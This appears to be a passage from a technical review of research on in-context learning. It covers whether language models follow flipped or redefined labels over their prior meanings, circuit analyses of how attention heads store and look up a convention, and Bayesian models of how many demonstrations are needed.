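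Wang measured how much a word's ordinary meaning persists after a prompt redefines it. The prompt included a glossary that defined "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". Wang subtracted the log-probability of "hospital" from that of "forest", and compared this margin with the margin when the prompt gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

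An instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights strongly preferred the new meaning, by 8.0 nats with "doctor" and by an average of 16.6 nats with the neutral words. The familiar word therefore reduced that margin by 8.6 nats. Across all 11 model settings tested, from 1 to 9 billion weights, the average reduction ranged from 1.3 to 2.7 nats.

Interference also tended to be larger when the model more strongly preferred the familiar meaning. After adjusting for factors such as word frequency and model size, Wang found that each additional nat of preference went with about 0.11 nats more interference, so only a small part of the preference carried over into the new context.

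Antonyms, such as "small" defined as "big", showed the least interference, at 1.2 nats on average. Unrelated pairs, such as "apple" defined as "river", averaged 4.0. The difference may partly come from the question, because the antonym prompts asked for a synonym while the others asked for a related word. The result therefore may not mean that flipped labels, which are usually opposites, cause less interference. Within the antonym group, a stronger prior didn't reliably predict more interference.

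### Why the studies disagree

Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of Wei and colleagues' conclusion, finding that small models do respond to flipped labels and that large ones don't fully overcome their priors. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as overriding a prior. Wei and colleagues ask whether most of a model's answers follow the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues ask whether the model can eventually learn flipped labels as well as default ones, which it can fail to do even if most of its answers follow the flipped labels.

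Accuracy can also make gradual progress look sudden. Imagine two models that start with a margin of −3 nats against the flipped label on a clear message. Demonstrations add 2.5 nats in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one, leaving margins of −0.5 and +1. The probabilities of the flipped label are then 0.38 and 0.73, but if every message is alike, the first model is never right and the second always is. (These figures are also invented.)

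Gao and Gao measured the margin itself in one family of models. With flipped labels, it rose over the range from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the models with 3 to 4 billion weights, the demonstrations and the ordinary meanings had about equal influence on the answer.

The number of demonstrations matters too. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, gave Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights just 16 demonstrations, half as many as Wei and colleagues used for two-label tasks. The small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, and seldom fell below chance. Kossen and colleagues tested Llama models of some of the same sizes with longer prompts and found that they learned flipped labels. Small models' apparent inability to learn flipped labels may therefore be partly due to having too few examples.

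These factors probably don't explain everything. Kossen and colleagues' models are also newer than GPT-3, and their main comparisons exclude tasks on which a model can't beat guessing even with default labels, while Wei and colleagues' averages include such tasks. But both sets of results are compatible with models responding more to flipped labels as model size and the number of demonstrations increase, with the prior still having some influence.

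### An override rate that is always zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that a few demonstrations can't override the meanings of labels in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The study covered eight models and eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

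The problem is in the definition. Let f(x) be the model's answer, y* the true label and φ(y*) the label that the flipped convention calls for. The override rate is

P[f(x) = y* and f(x) = φ(y*)].

The flip φ always replaces a label with a different one. If a review's true label is "POS", its flipped label is "NEG", and no answer can match both. The rate of answers that match both is therefore zero whether a model follows the convention, ignores it, or guesses, so it provides no evidence about whether models can override their priors.

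The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, as counting predictions that are correct under the inverted mapping. This is a sensible measure, which the paper reports separately as "prompt alignment". After eight demonstrations, prompt alignment for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights was 51.6% and 52.6% on two sets of movie reviews. Both figures are close to chance, but the model did learn from the demonstrations. Without them, its answers agreed with the flipped labels on only about 10% of reviews in the second set, so eight examples raised agreement by 43 points.

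The appendix gives accuracies on the ordinary labels for all eight models. Subtracting them from 100 gives each model's agreement with the flipped labels, in per cent, here for the second set of reviews:

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.5 | 21.5 | 16.6 | 33.6 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 9.6 | 13.4 | 23.6 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
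| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 36.2 | 23.9 | 28.3 | 32.0 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 15.8 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 51.1 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 10.4 | 9.9 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 37.0 |

Every model agreed with the flipped labels more often after eight demonstrations than after one, two or four. The Llama 3.1 base model followed them most of the time, although it has only 8 billion weights. Gemma 3 4B mostly kept to the ordinary labels and shifted toward the flipped ones less than either the smaller or the larger Gemma model, so size doesn't explain all the differences. Agreement was still rising at eight demonstrations, so these results don't show where it would have stopped rising.

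The prompts also made it harder for the model to override its prior, because they stated the ordinary task. They described the model as a sentiment classifier and instructed it to label each review "POS" or "NEG", then gave demonstrations with those labels swapped. The demonstrations therefore conflicted with an explicit instruction as well as with the model's prior. Wei and colleagues' standard prompts used a plain input-and-output format instead.

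The study's pessimistic conclusion has better support in tasks with more than two labels. For news articles, every label was moved one step around a cycle, so "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. After eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model gave the ordinary label 43.9% of the time and the new one only 20.8%. The remaining 35% of its answers fitted neither rule. With four topics, eight demonstrations provide only about two examples of each, which may be enough to weaken the old meanings but not to establish the new ones.

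On one paraphrase task, demonstrations with flipped labels raised this model's accuracy on the ordinary labels from 40.6% to 71.6%, apparently because the examples still helped it recognise the task.

Krishna Kumar recommends fine-tuning or other special methods for labels with non-standard meanings. That may be good advice for some models and tasks, but the zero rate doesn't support it. A more useful measure would be how often flipped demonstrations change a model's answer to the flipped label, counting only inputs to which the model gives the ordinary label without demonstrations.

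### A theory of why larger models are swayed more

Shi and colleagues propose that larger models respond more to contradictory labels because they use more features of the prompt, including unimportant ones. They show this mathematically in two simplified settings.

In the first, each input x is a list of numbers, and its label is y = ⟨w, x⟩, a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights w differ in each prompt, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations. The model is a single attention layer. The rank r of its attention matrix stands in for model size and limits how many independent directions in the input the model can use.

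Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the others. A larger model also uses directions with less variation. This helps if those directions affect the labels, but otherwise they only let in noise. Suppose the smaller model already covers everything relevant, and the prompt has M demonstrations whose labels contain random errors with variance σ². Increasing the rank from r to r′ then adds approximately

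(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

to the expected squared error, where S is the variance of the correct labels. With 16 demonstrations and eight extra directions, each additional unit of label noise adds half a unit of error. More demonstrations reduce the problem, because random errors partly cancel out.

In the second setting, labels depend on a pair of yes-or-no features, and the size of the two-layer model is measured by its number of attention heads. Again, the best small model concentrates on the most important features, while the best large model covers all the features. In an example with eight features, two of them important, the smaller model takes in half as much noise as the larger one.

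The researchers also looked for this difference in real models. They added an irrelevant sentence to each movie review and measured attention in the final layer on 100 prompts. Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the original review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both sentences. This fits the theory, but the researchers compared only two models, and attention to a sentence doesn't establish that the sentence affected the answer.

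The theory treats flipped labels as random errors, so it fits partly flipped labels better than a consistent private convention, such as a user always calling urgent messages "cold". In the first setting, the model's prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels, so reversing the sign of every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the model's size. The model also has no prior in favour of the original rule, because its training makes w and −w equally likely.

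The theory can help explain why larger models lose more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rises towards one half, where the labels become random. It doesn't explain why larger models follow the opposite rule when every label is flipped. Explaining that would require a theory in which the label words have meanings before the prompt begins.

### Images that contradict expectations

Newer evidence that larger models can set aside their priors comes from models that take images as well as text. In 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether demonstrations from the same task would make such models rely more on the image (*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*). They used pictures such as a peacock with three legs. A model asked how many legs are visible may answer "two" because peacocks normally have two.

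The five tasks were counting legs, naming an animal's colour, identifying the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces and describing where one object is relative to another. The main test set had 650 ordinary images and 510 that conflicted with expectations. The researchers balanced the answers in the demonstrations where possible, so a model couldn't improve by favouring a common answer.

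With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the conflicting images rose by 27.2 percentage points for the Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 points for the one with 32 billion. On ordinary images, it rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 for the smaller. This suggests that the demonstrations did not mainly teach the answer format, which should have improved accuracy on both kinds of image. In the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on conflicting images, and on the direction task the 8-billion model's accuracy on conflicting images fell by 11.5 points.

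Five models with 27 to 38 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families, improved by between 9.7 and 30.3 points on ordinary and conflicting images combined.

The researchers also blocked the parts of the image representation that most suggested the expected answer, without giving any demonstrations. This raised the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model's accuracy on the counting task from 40.9% to 58.8% and worked better than blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts, which suggests that the prior was causing some of the errors.

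Demonstrations helped less when the model lacked the underlying skill. In a separate test, they didn't reliably improve counting of 8 to 16 simple shapes. For 10 and 15 shapes, accuracy was lower with demonstrations than without them.

The conflict in these results differs from flipped labels because "three" still means three. The demonstrations encourage the model to use an ability it already has, which is closer to task recognition than to learning that "cold" means urgent. The study supports the idea that larger models can give more weight to the prompt when it contradicts their expectations, but it doesn't test whether they can attach an opposite meaning to a word.

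### Annotation in 2026 and the strongest models

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this more directly on annotation tasks, where models label texts according to a codebook, which defines each label. When the labels in the demonstrations were reassigned, the models' predictions moved towards the new assignment, and the original codebook only partly counteracted this. Even when the definitions and demonstrations both used the new assignment, the models usually performed worse than with the original one. This resembles the gap that Kossen and colleagues found, although here the models also had written definitions to help them.

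The flipped-label experiments by Wei, Kossen, Shi, Krishna Kumar and their colleagues used models from GPT-3 to Gemma 3, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. If the trend with size continues, the strongest models should follow flipped labels more readily than these did. But the assistants most people use are instruction-tuned, and Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned PaLM models did no better than guessing with flipped labels, even at 540 billion weights. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a current assistant will file a user's urgent messages under "cold".

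## How a model stores and looks up a convention

Testing a model's answers can show that it follows a convention, but not how examples earlier in the prompt change its answer. The most detailed explanation so far is in Gao and Gao's November 2026 paper, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. A circuit is a set of parts inside a model that together produce a particular behaviour. Gao and Gao worked mainly with three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and took most of their measurements from Qwen3-4B.

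Each line in their prompts has a sentence, an arrow and a label, except the last, which stops at the arrow. In the inbox with flipped labels, that last line would be the message about signing the lease.

### Attention heads

Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward block to the model's internal state for each token. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

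At the position that receives information, a head computes a query. At every position it can draw on, it computes a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score s. The head turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

The head then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the state at the receiving position. A position's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value determines what the head copies from it.

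A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no position matches its query well. In that case, it typically puts most of its weight on the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink.

One well-known type of attention head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

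### Activation patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which heads matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the output of one part with the saved version. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. Overwriting a part that only detects English would have no effect, because both prompts are in English.

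A simpler method, ablation, removes a part of the model by replacing its output with zero or an average. This can miss parts that back each other up, because if either of two heads can do a job, removing one changes little. Patching can miss parts in a similar way, and it only reveals parts that respond to the difference between the two chosen prompts.

Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that differed only in one sentence, one label or the final message. They compared each group of heads with a random group of the same size from the same layers. When they chose a group using one set of prompts, they retested it on a new set.

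### A slot at each label

In this account, each label token becomes a slot, like an entry in a lookup table. The label "cold" follows the plumber's message, and the state at that token comes to hold both the label and that message's class, "urgent". Attention heads in later layers read the class through their keys and the label through their values.

Gao and Gao first traced the effect of exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt. When they copied the keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt in every layer, they reproduced the entire 7.2-nat shift in the margin. They point out that this result is uninformative because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so the copying would reproduce the full shift even in a model with random weights. In a more informative test, they copied only the values, and only in layers 21 to 29, and still reproduced 86% of the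 shift.

They also traced the effect of changing the class of one sentence, as if "cold" had followed the lake photos. The keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. In the eight heads that most sharply picked out matching slots, the keys carried 0.55 nats and the values carried 0.10 in the opposite direction. With the exchanged labels, the values in these heads had carried 2.16 nats and the keys 0.56 in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the model carries the class and the label separately.

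About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23, called writers, put the class into the slot. Each attends from a label back to the words of its sentence. The top twenty together account for 64% to 92% of the effect, but no single head accounts for more than 5%. Knocking out six named writers had no more effect than knocking out six random heads, so the evidence for the group's role is stronger than the evidence for any particular head's.

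The class has to be something the model already represents. Some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word or about digits, never worked, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Gao and Gao couldn't find these features in a simple form in the model's states. When they wrote the missing class into the slots and the final position by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The link is correlational, but it suggests that "urgent" would make a good key and "third letter is a vowel" a poor one. It also fits the idea that a private convention attaches a new label to a familiar distinction.

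### Matching the new message

At the final arrow, the model needs the class of the new message. In Qwen3-4B, two attention heads supply much of this information. When Gao and Gao replaced the final sentence with one of the opposite class, the margin changed by 1.33 nats. The outputs of these two heads carried 40% of that change, or about 0.53 nats, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carried less than 0.05 nats.

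About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, then compare this class with the keys in the slots. For the lease, they give more weight to the slots marked urgent and copy the label "cold" from them. Readers resemble induction heads, except that they match the class of a message instead of an exact token. Later heads and feed-forward blocks turn much of what the readers copy into label probabilities.

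Knocking out twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on fresh prompts, while knocking out twenty random heads changed it by 0.02. In another test, replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs from a prompt containing a sentence of the opposite class reproduced about 60% of the effect of changing the sentence itself. The same replacement reproduced around half of the effect in Llama-3.2-3B and all of it in SmolLM3-3B.

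Many heads share the work, partly because each has little influence on the output. No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The heads also differ in what they carry. Disabling seventeen of the twenty readers caused a loss of 0.89 nats on prompts with rare-word labels, and making the other three four times stronger recovered only about half of that, so the disabled heads must have carried something those three lacked.

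### A gate that opens when a label repeats

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would often be wrong. Qwen3-4B copies mainly when some label in the prompt has already appeared twice. With one demonstration per class, it retrieved the right label about 20% of the time. This rose to 60% to 80% with two per class and 96% with six. It could also retrieve a label that appeared only once, as long as the other labels repeated.

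Gao and Gao trace this to a signal they call the gate. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of it, and later heads collect the result at the final arrow. The signal measured about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they didn't. Knocking out the sixteen heads lowered it from 18.3 to −0.3, while knocking out sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. The sixteen heads therefore explain only about half of the difference between repeated and unrepeated labels, and the source of the rest is unknown.

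The gate works mainly by making the attention sink less attractive to the readers. Suppose that twelve slots include six matches with a score of 2 and six others with a score of 0, that the sink has a score of 6.5, and that all other tokens are negligible. (These scores are made up.) The weight on the matching slots is

6e² / (6e² + 6 + e^6.5) ≈ 0.06.

If the gate lowers the sink's score by 3, the weight rises to 0.53, and the reader goes from copying little from the slots to mostly copying the matching label. In the real model, adding the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching slots by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Random signals of the same size changed it by at most 0.2.

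The gate is less fully explained than the slots. In Qwen3-4B, only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer passed through the readers' queries, and Gao and Gao haven't identified the parts that carry the rest. The gate is also much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still produced a label on 67% of prompts without a repeat, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

An experiment with a small model trained from scratch suggests why a gate might develop. When the demonstrations always predicted the answer, the model learned to look up labels but formed no gate. When the training was changed so that looking up a label helped only if some label had repeated, the model learned the task in four of five runs and developed a gate in all four of those. Ordinary pretraining text may create similar pressure, though a synthetic task can't confirm this.

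### Brakes on the latest label

The readers give higher scores to recent slots, with the last slot scoring 0.5 to 0.85 nats above the first. If the last example in the inbox is labelled "hot", this bias alone would pull the answer for the lease towards "hot", regardless of the earlier examples.

Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, counteract this by lowering the probability of the label the model has just seen. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Knocking them out raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while knocking out 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But the model then tended to favor whichever label came last. The brakes therefore lower the margin on average but also make the model less dependent on the order of the examples. Even with the brakes intact, reordering the examples moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

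### Whether the named parts are enough

Gao and Gao also tried keeping only the heads they had named and replacing the output of all the others at the final position. With 79 heads kept, the model retained about 60% of its margin. They later added 110 heads found in tests with meaningful labels, for a total of 189, or about a sixth of the model's heads.

With these 189 heads, the margin for labels such as "foo" and "bar" was 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 in the intact model and -0.09 with a random set of similar heads. The named heads are enough to produce the right answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully, since the margin is more than twice the original. Many of the heads left out normally reduce it. The test also left every earlier position running normally, so it doesn't show how the slots form.

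### Splitting the margin between examples and meaning

Gao and Gao separated the influence of the demonstrations from that of the labels' ordinary meanings. They used pairs of prompts, each with twelve demonstrations, to test four distinctions, such as animals versus food and English versus Spanish. One prompt in each pair used the natural labels, and the other swapped them.

Let R be the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meaning of the words. With natural labels, both favour the right answer. With flipped labels, they oppose each other:

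natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

The average margins for Qwen3-4B were 5.40 and 0.35 nats. Half their sum gives R, and half their difference gives P:

R = (5.40 + 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.87

P = (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 ≈ 2.52

If the inbox followed these averages, the demonstrations would favour "cold" for the lease by 2.87 nats, and the ordinary meaning would favour "hot" by 2.52. The difference of 0.35 nats would give "cold" a probability of 0.59. With natural labels, the two effects would add up and give "hot" a probability above 0.99.

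This arithmetic works for any two margins, so it doesn't by itself show that a model contains two separate processes. Other tests give some evidence that it does. Removing most of the feed-forward blocks lowered performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, which suggests that much of the meaning comes from outside the lookup circuit.

R, the strength of the demonstrations, depends on the label words as well as the examples. It was 2.87 nats, but the margin with arbitrary labels, where meaning shouldn't contribute, was only about 1.6. Gao and Gao's explanation is that more heads can copy a familiar word like "animal" than an arbitrary token.

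### Model size and instruction tuning

The same measurements at four sizes of Qwen3 base model help explain the finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. This table also includes the instruction-tuned 4B model. Margins, R and P are in nats, and the last column converts the average flipped margin to a probability:

| Model | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) | Probability of the flipped label |
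|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| 1.7B base | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 4B base | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.59 |
| 8B base | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| 4B instruction-tuned | 14.05 | 0.55 | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.63 |

Larger models have stronger priors, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with size, and by 8 billion weights it clearly exceeds that of the prior. The smallest model already had readers, brakes and a working gate, so in this family the ability to override a prior seems to come from a gradual change in the balance between the two influences, without any new component.

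Gao and Gao give much of the credit to heads that reduce the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of these heads rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, in step with the flipped margin. But the readers' combined effect also rose with each increase in model size, from 2.1 nats to 5.9. A correlation across only four models can't show which change matters more.

Instruction tuning made both influences about two and a half times stronger and left their ratio almost unchanged. The 189 heads from the base model still kept 79% of R, while a random set of heads kept none, so instruction tuning seems to have preserved most of the lookup circuit.

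Gao and Gao also conclude that instruction tuning made the model suppress P more. Removing a group of unnamed heads raised P by 4.9 nats in the instruction-tuned model and by about 2 in the base model. But everything else increased by about as much between the two models, so the difference may reflect a general rise in strength.

The flipped margin of 0.55 nats is small compared with the two opposing parts, which are about 7 nats each. Each part is uncertain by around 0.8 nats, so the advantage of the demonstrations isn't well established. The margin is also an average over many prompts. Because the two parts nearly cancel, a modest difference between messages could produce a confident "cold" for one and a confident "hot" for the next. The probabilities in the table describe a message with the average margin and are not accuracy rates.

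### Limits of the account

The study mostly covers sorting short sentences into two classes, with at most twelve demonstrations, in models of up to 8 billion weights. It doesn't cover written instructions or longer tasks. Correcting an assistant's filing over several chat turns is a rather different situation, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 may divide the work of storing and looking up a convention differently.

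Gao and Gao fitted a formula for each reader head's attention on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula worked for most heads when there were fewer slots per class, but with eighteen demonstrations it overestimated attention to the matching slots in over 90% of heads. Each head seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching slots, however many there are. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

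### Heads that copy "false" labels

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had already outlined a similar process, in which the model merges each demonstration into its label token, then finds the demonstrations most similar to the new input and copies from them. The paper also reports other mechanisms that work in parallel. Gao and Gao's main additions are the gate, the brakes and the separation of keys from values.

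In an earlier study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the same kind of copying as a fault. They gave models demonstrations with consistently wrong labels, such as "business" for every technology story. They then used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into label probabilities, as if the model had stopped there.

In GPT-J, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar accuracy in the early layers, then to different accuracy from around layers 13 and 14. With incorrect labels, average accuracy on 14 datasets was 47.7% if the model stopped after layer 16 and 37.4% if it ran to the end. Halawi and colleagues call this drop overthinking, because the later layers replace some right answers with wrong ones.

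Stopping early improved accuracy much less in two other models, by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each accuracy figure. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights showed the effect on all 14 datasets, although the size of the effect isn't clear from that count. Even in GPT-J, the intermediate answers were right less than half the time, so the model doesn't always reach the ordinary answer before it switches to another.

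The researchers traced part of the change to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class and make those labels more likely. They chose five of these heads in GPT-J using a toy dataset and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads had little benefit and sometimes widened the gap.

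By this description, a false induction head does the same job as one of Gao and Gao's readers. Whether the copied label is false depends on the standard used to score it, and for the user who files urgent messages under "cold", these heads would be producing the right answer. Removing them probably did little harm with correct labels because the model's prior could supply those labels without them, but the prior couldn't supply "kip" or "dov".

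### The cost of removing them

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found similar heads while studying off-by-one addition, where the answer is the ordinary sum plus one. After examples like 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the answer to 3+3 should be 7. All six models tested could learn this task from examples, and each became more accurate with more examples.

The researchers traced the process in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. At each answer in the demonstrations, one group of attention heads registers the difference between the expected sum and the number shown. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves that difference and applies it to the new sum. A third group, in the last two layers, combines the results.

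With 16 demonstrations, the model got 86% of off-by-one sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads from the second group with outputs from ordinary addition, the model's accuracy fell to zero, and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

The same six heads also contributed to a letter-shifting cipher, multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters, and addition in base 8. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that removing heads like these to make a model more truthful may damage useful abilities. Disabling them to stop a model from copying errors would probably also make the model worse at learning a user's conventions.

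Their result suggests that a model could also handle flipped labels by first working out that the lease is "hot" and then applying a learned swap, instead of looking up "urgent" and finding "cold". Halawi and colleagues' intermediate answers fit this two-step process fairly well, while Gao and Gao's slots support direct lookup. Models may use both methods, and none of these studies directly compares them on the same flipped labels.

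The learned adjustments were fairly crude. In base-8 addition, the model has to change the ordinary sum only when a carry occurs. When the correct answer required changing just the last digit, the model left both digits unchanged in 83 of 100 cases. A convention that swaps "hot" and "cold" only for messages from work might cause similar errors.

### One mislabelled example

Copying from examples also makes a model vulnerable to a user's mistakes. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four models on two tasks that the models could do only when given examples. In one, the model had to infer which arithmetic operation the examples used. Changing a single example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, and accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. When the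 changed example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues link the problem to early heads that give too much weight to particular positions and to late heads that are easily swayed by the odd example. Removing five to ten such heads improved performance by up to 11% in relative terms, while removing random heads made it worse. In Qwen3-4B, however, the improvement was at most 2%, so these heads explain only a small part of that model's errors.

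### Separate heads for the list of labels

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide the heads differently. They find that some heads make the demonstrated labels likely as a group, while others favour the correct label over the rest. The first kind would narrow the answer to "hot" or "cold", and the second would choose between them.

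The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, eight demonstrations and seven datasets. Removing the top 3% of group-label heads cut the share of answers that were among the demonstrated labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of label-choosing heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by about 10%. A separate mechanism for the set of labels would fit Liu's finding that models treat the labels they have seen as the list of possible answers.

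Yang and colleagues found that induction heads overlap mostly with the group-label heads, which seems to conflict with Gao and Gao's claim that readers select the matching label. The difference may partly come from how each team classifies a head. Gao and Gao found that a single reader favours the matching slots only slightly, so it copies both labels, and a measure based on its total effect on the labels would count it as a group-label head. The slight preference could still decide the answer when added over dozens of heads.

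Which heads are involved also depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues found group-label heads using ordinary words as labels, but removing those heads had little effect when the labels were replaced with tokens such as "0" and "1". Gao and Gao had to add 110 heads to their circuit to account for meaningful words. Identifying the heads that handle "hot" and "cold" may therefore not fully explain how the same model handles "kip" and "dov".

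## How many examples it takes

With a dozen demonstrations of flipped labels, Gao and Gao's models were close to evenly split between the user's convention and the ordinary meaning. How many more examples the models would need to follow the user's convention consistently depends on the strength of their prior for the ordinary meaning and on how much evidence each example adds. Some researchers treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which combines both quantities in one formula.

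### Examples as evidence

A Bayesian learner starts with odds on each possible explanation. Each observation multiplies those odds by how much better one explanation predicts it than the other. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log-odds after N examples = prior log-odds + evidence from the N examples

In the inbox example, one explanation is that the user calls urgent messages "cold", and the other is that the user means the words normally. If an urgent message labelled "cold" is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely under the first explanation as under the second, it adds one nat to the log-odds in favour of the first. When each explanation fully determines the label, these log-odds equal the margin.

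Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how a language model might come to behave this way. Documents tend to keep to one pattern. A short biography, for example, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers the pattern, which they call a concept, predicts the next word better. Given a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, it can infer the same concept and complete "Marie Curie was". Its answer is an average over concepts:

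p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example changes the weights in this average. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one has been multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays negative, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially.

A list of examples is unusual text, which complicates the proof. Ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump between examples adds some noise. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy still approaches the best possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text per jump.

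The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept was among those in the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the model they tested on concepts outside the training set failed to learn them. Taken literally, this would mean that models cannot learn most private conventions. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might still learn unfamiliar concepts by combining familiar meanings with general operations such as copying, roughly as Gao and Gao's lookup circuit does.

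### Diminishing returns

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes a formula in which the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly each additional example adds less. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as it would for an ideal learner given equally informative examples. The probability of following the examples, plotted against N^(1−α), is an S-curve that rises slowly at first, steeply when the probability is around one half, and then slowly again.

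The slowdown is an empirical correction to the Bayesian formula and doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem itself. The researchers begin with evidence proportional to N, then discount it because earlier studies had found that a model's loss on the Nth example falls as a power of N.

The model breaks even, with a probability of one half, when the evidence equals the prior:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that the prior log-odds are −4, or about 55 to 1 against the user's convention, and that γ is one nat. An ideal learner breaks even after 4 examples. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so the model needs 16. If the prior is twice as strong, at −8, it needs 64. This table gives the probability of following the convention in each case. (All of these values are illustrative.)

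| Learner | 0 examples | 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, prior −4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| α = 0.5, prior −4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
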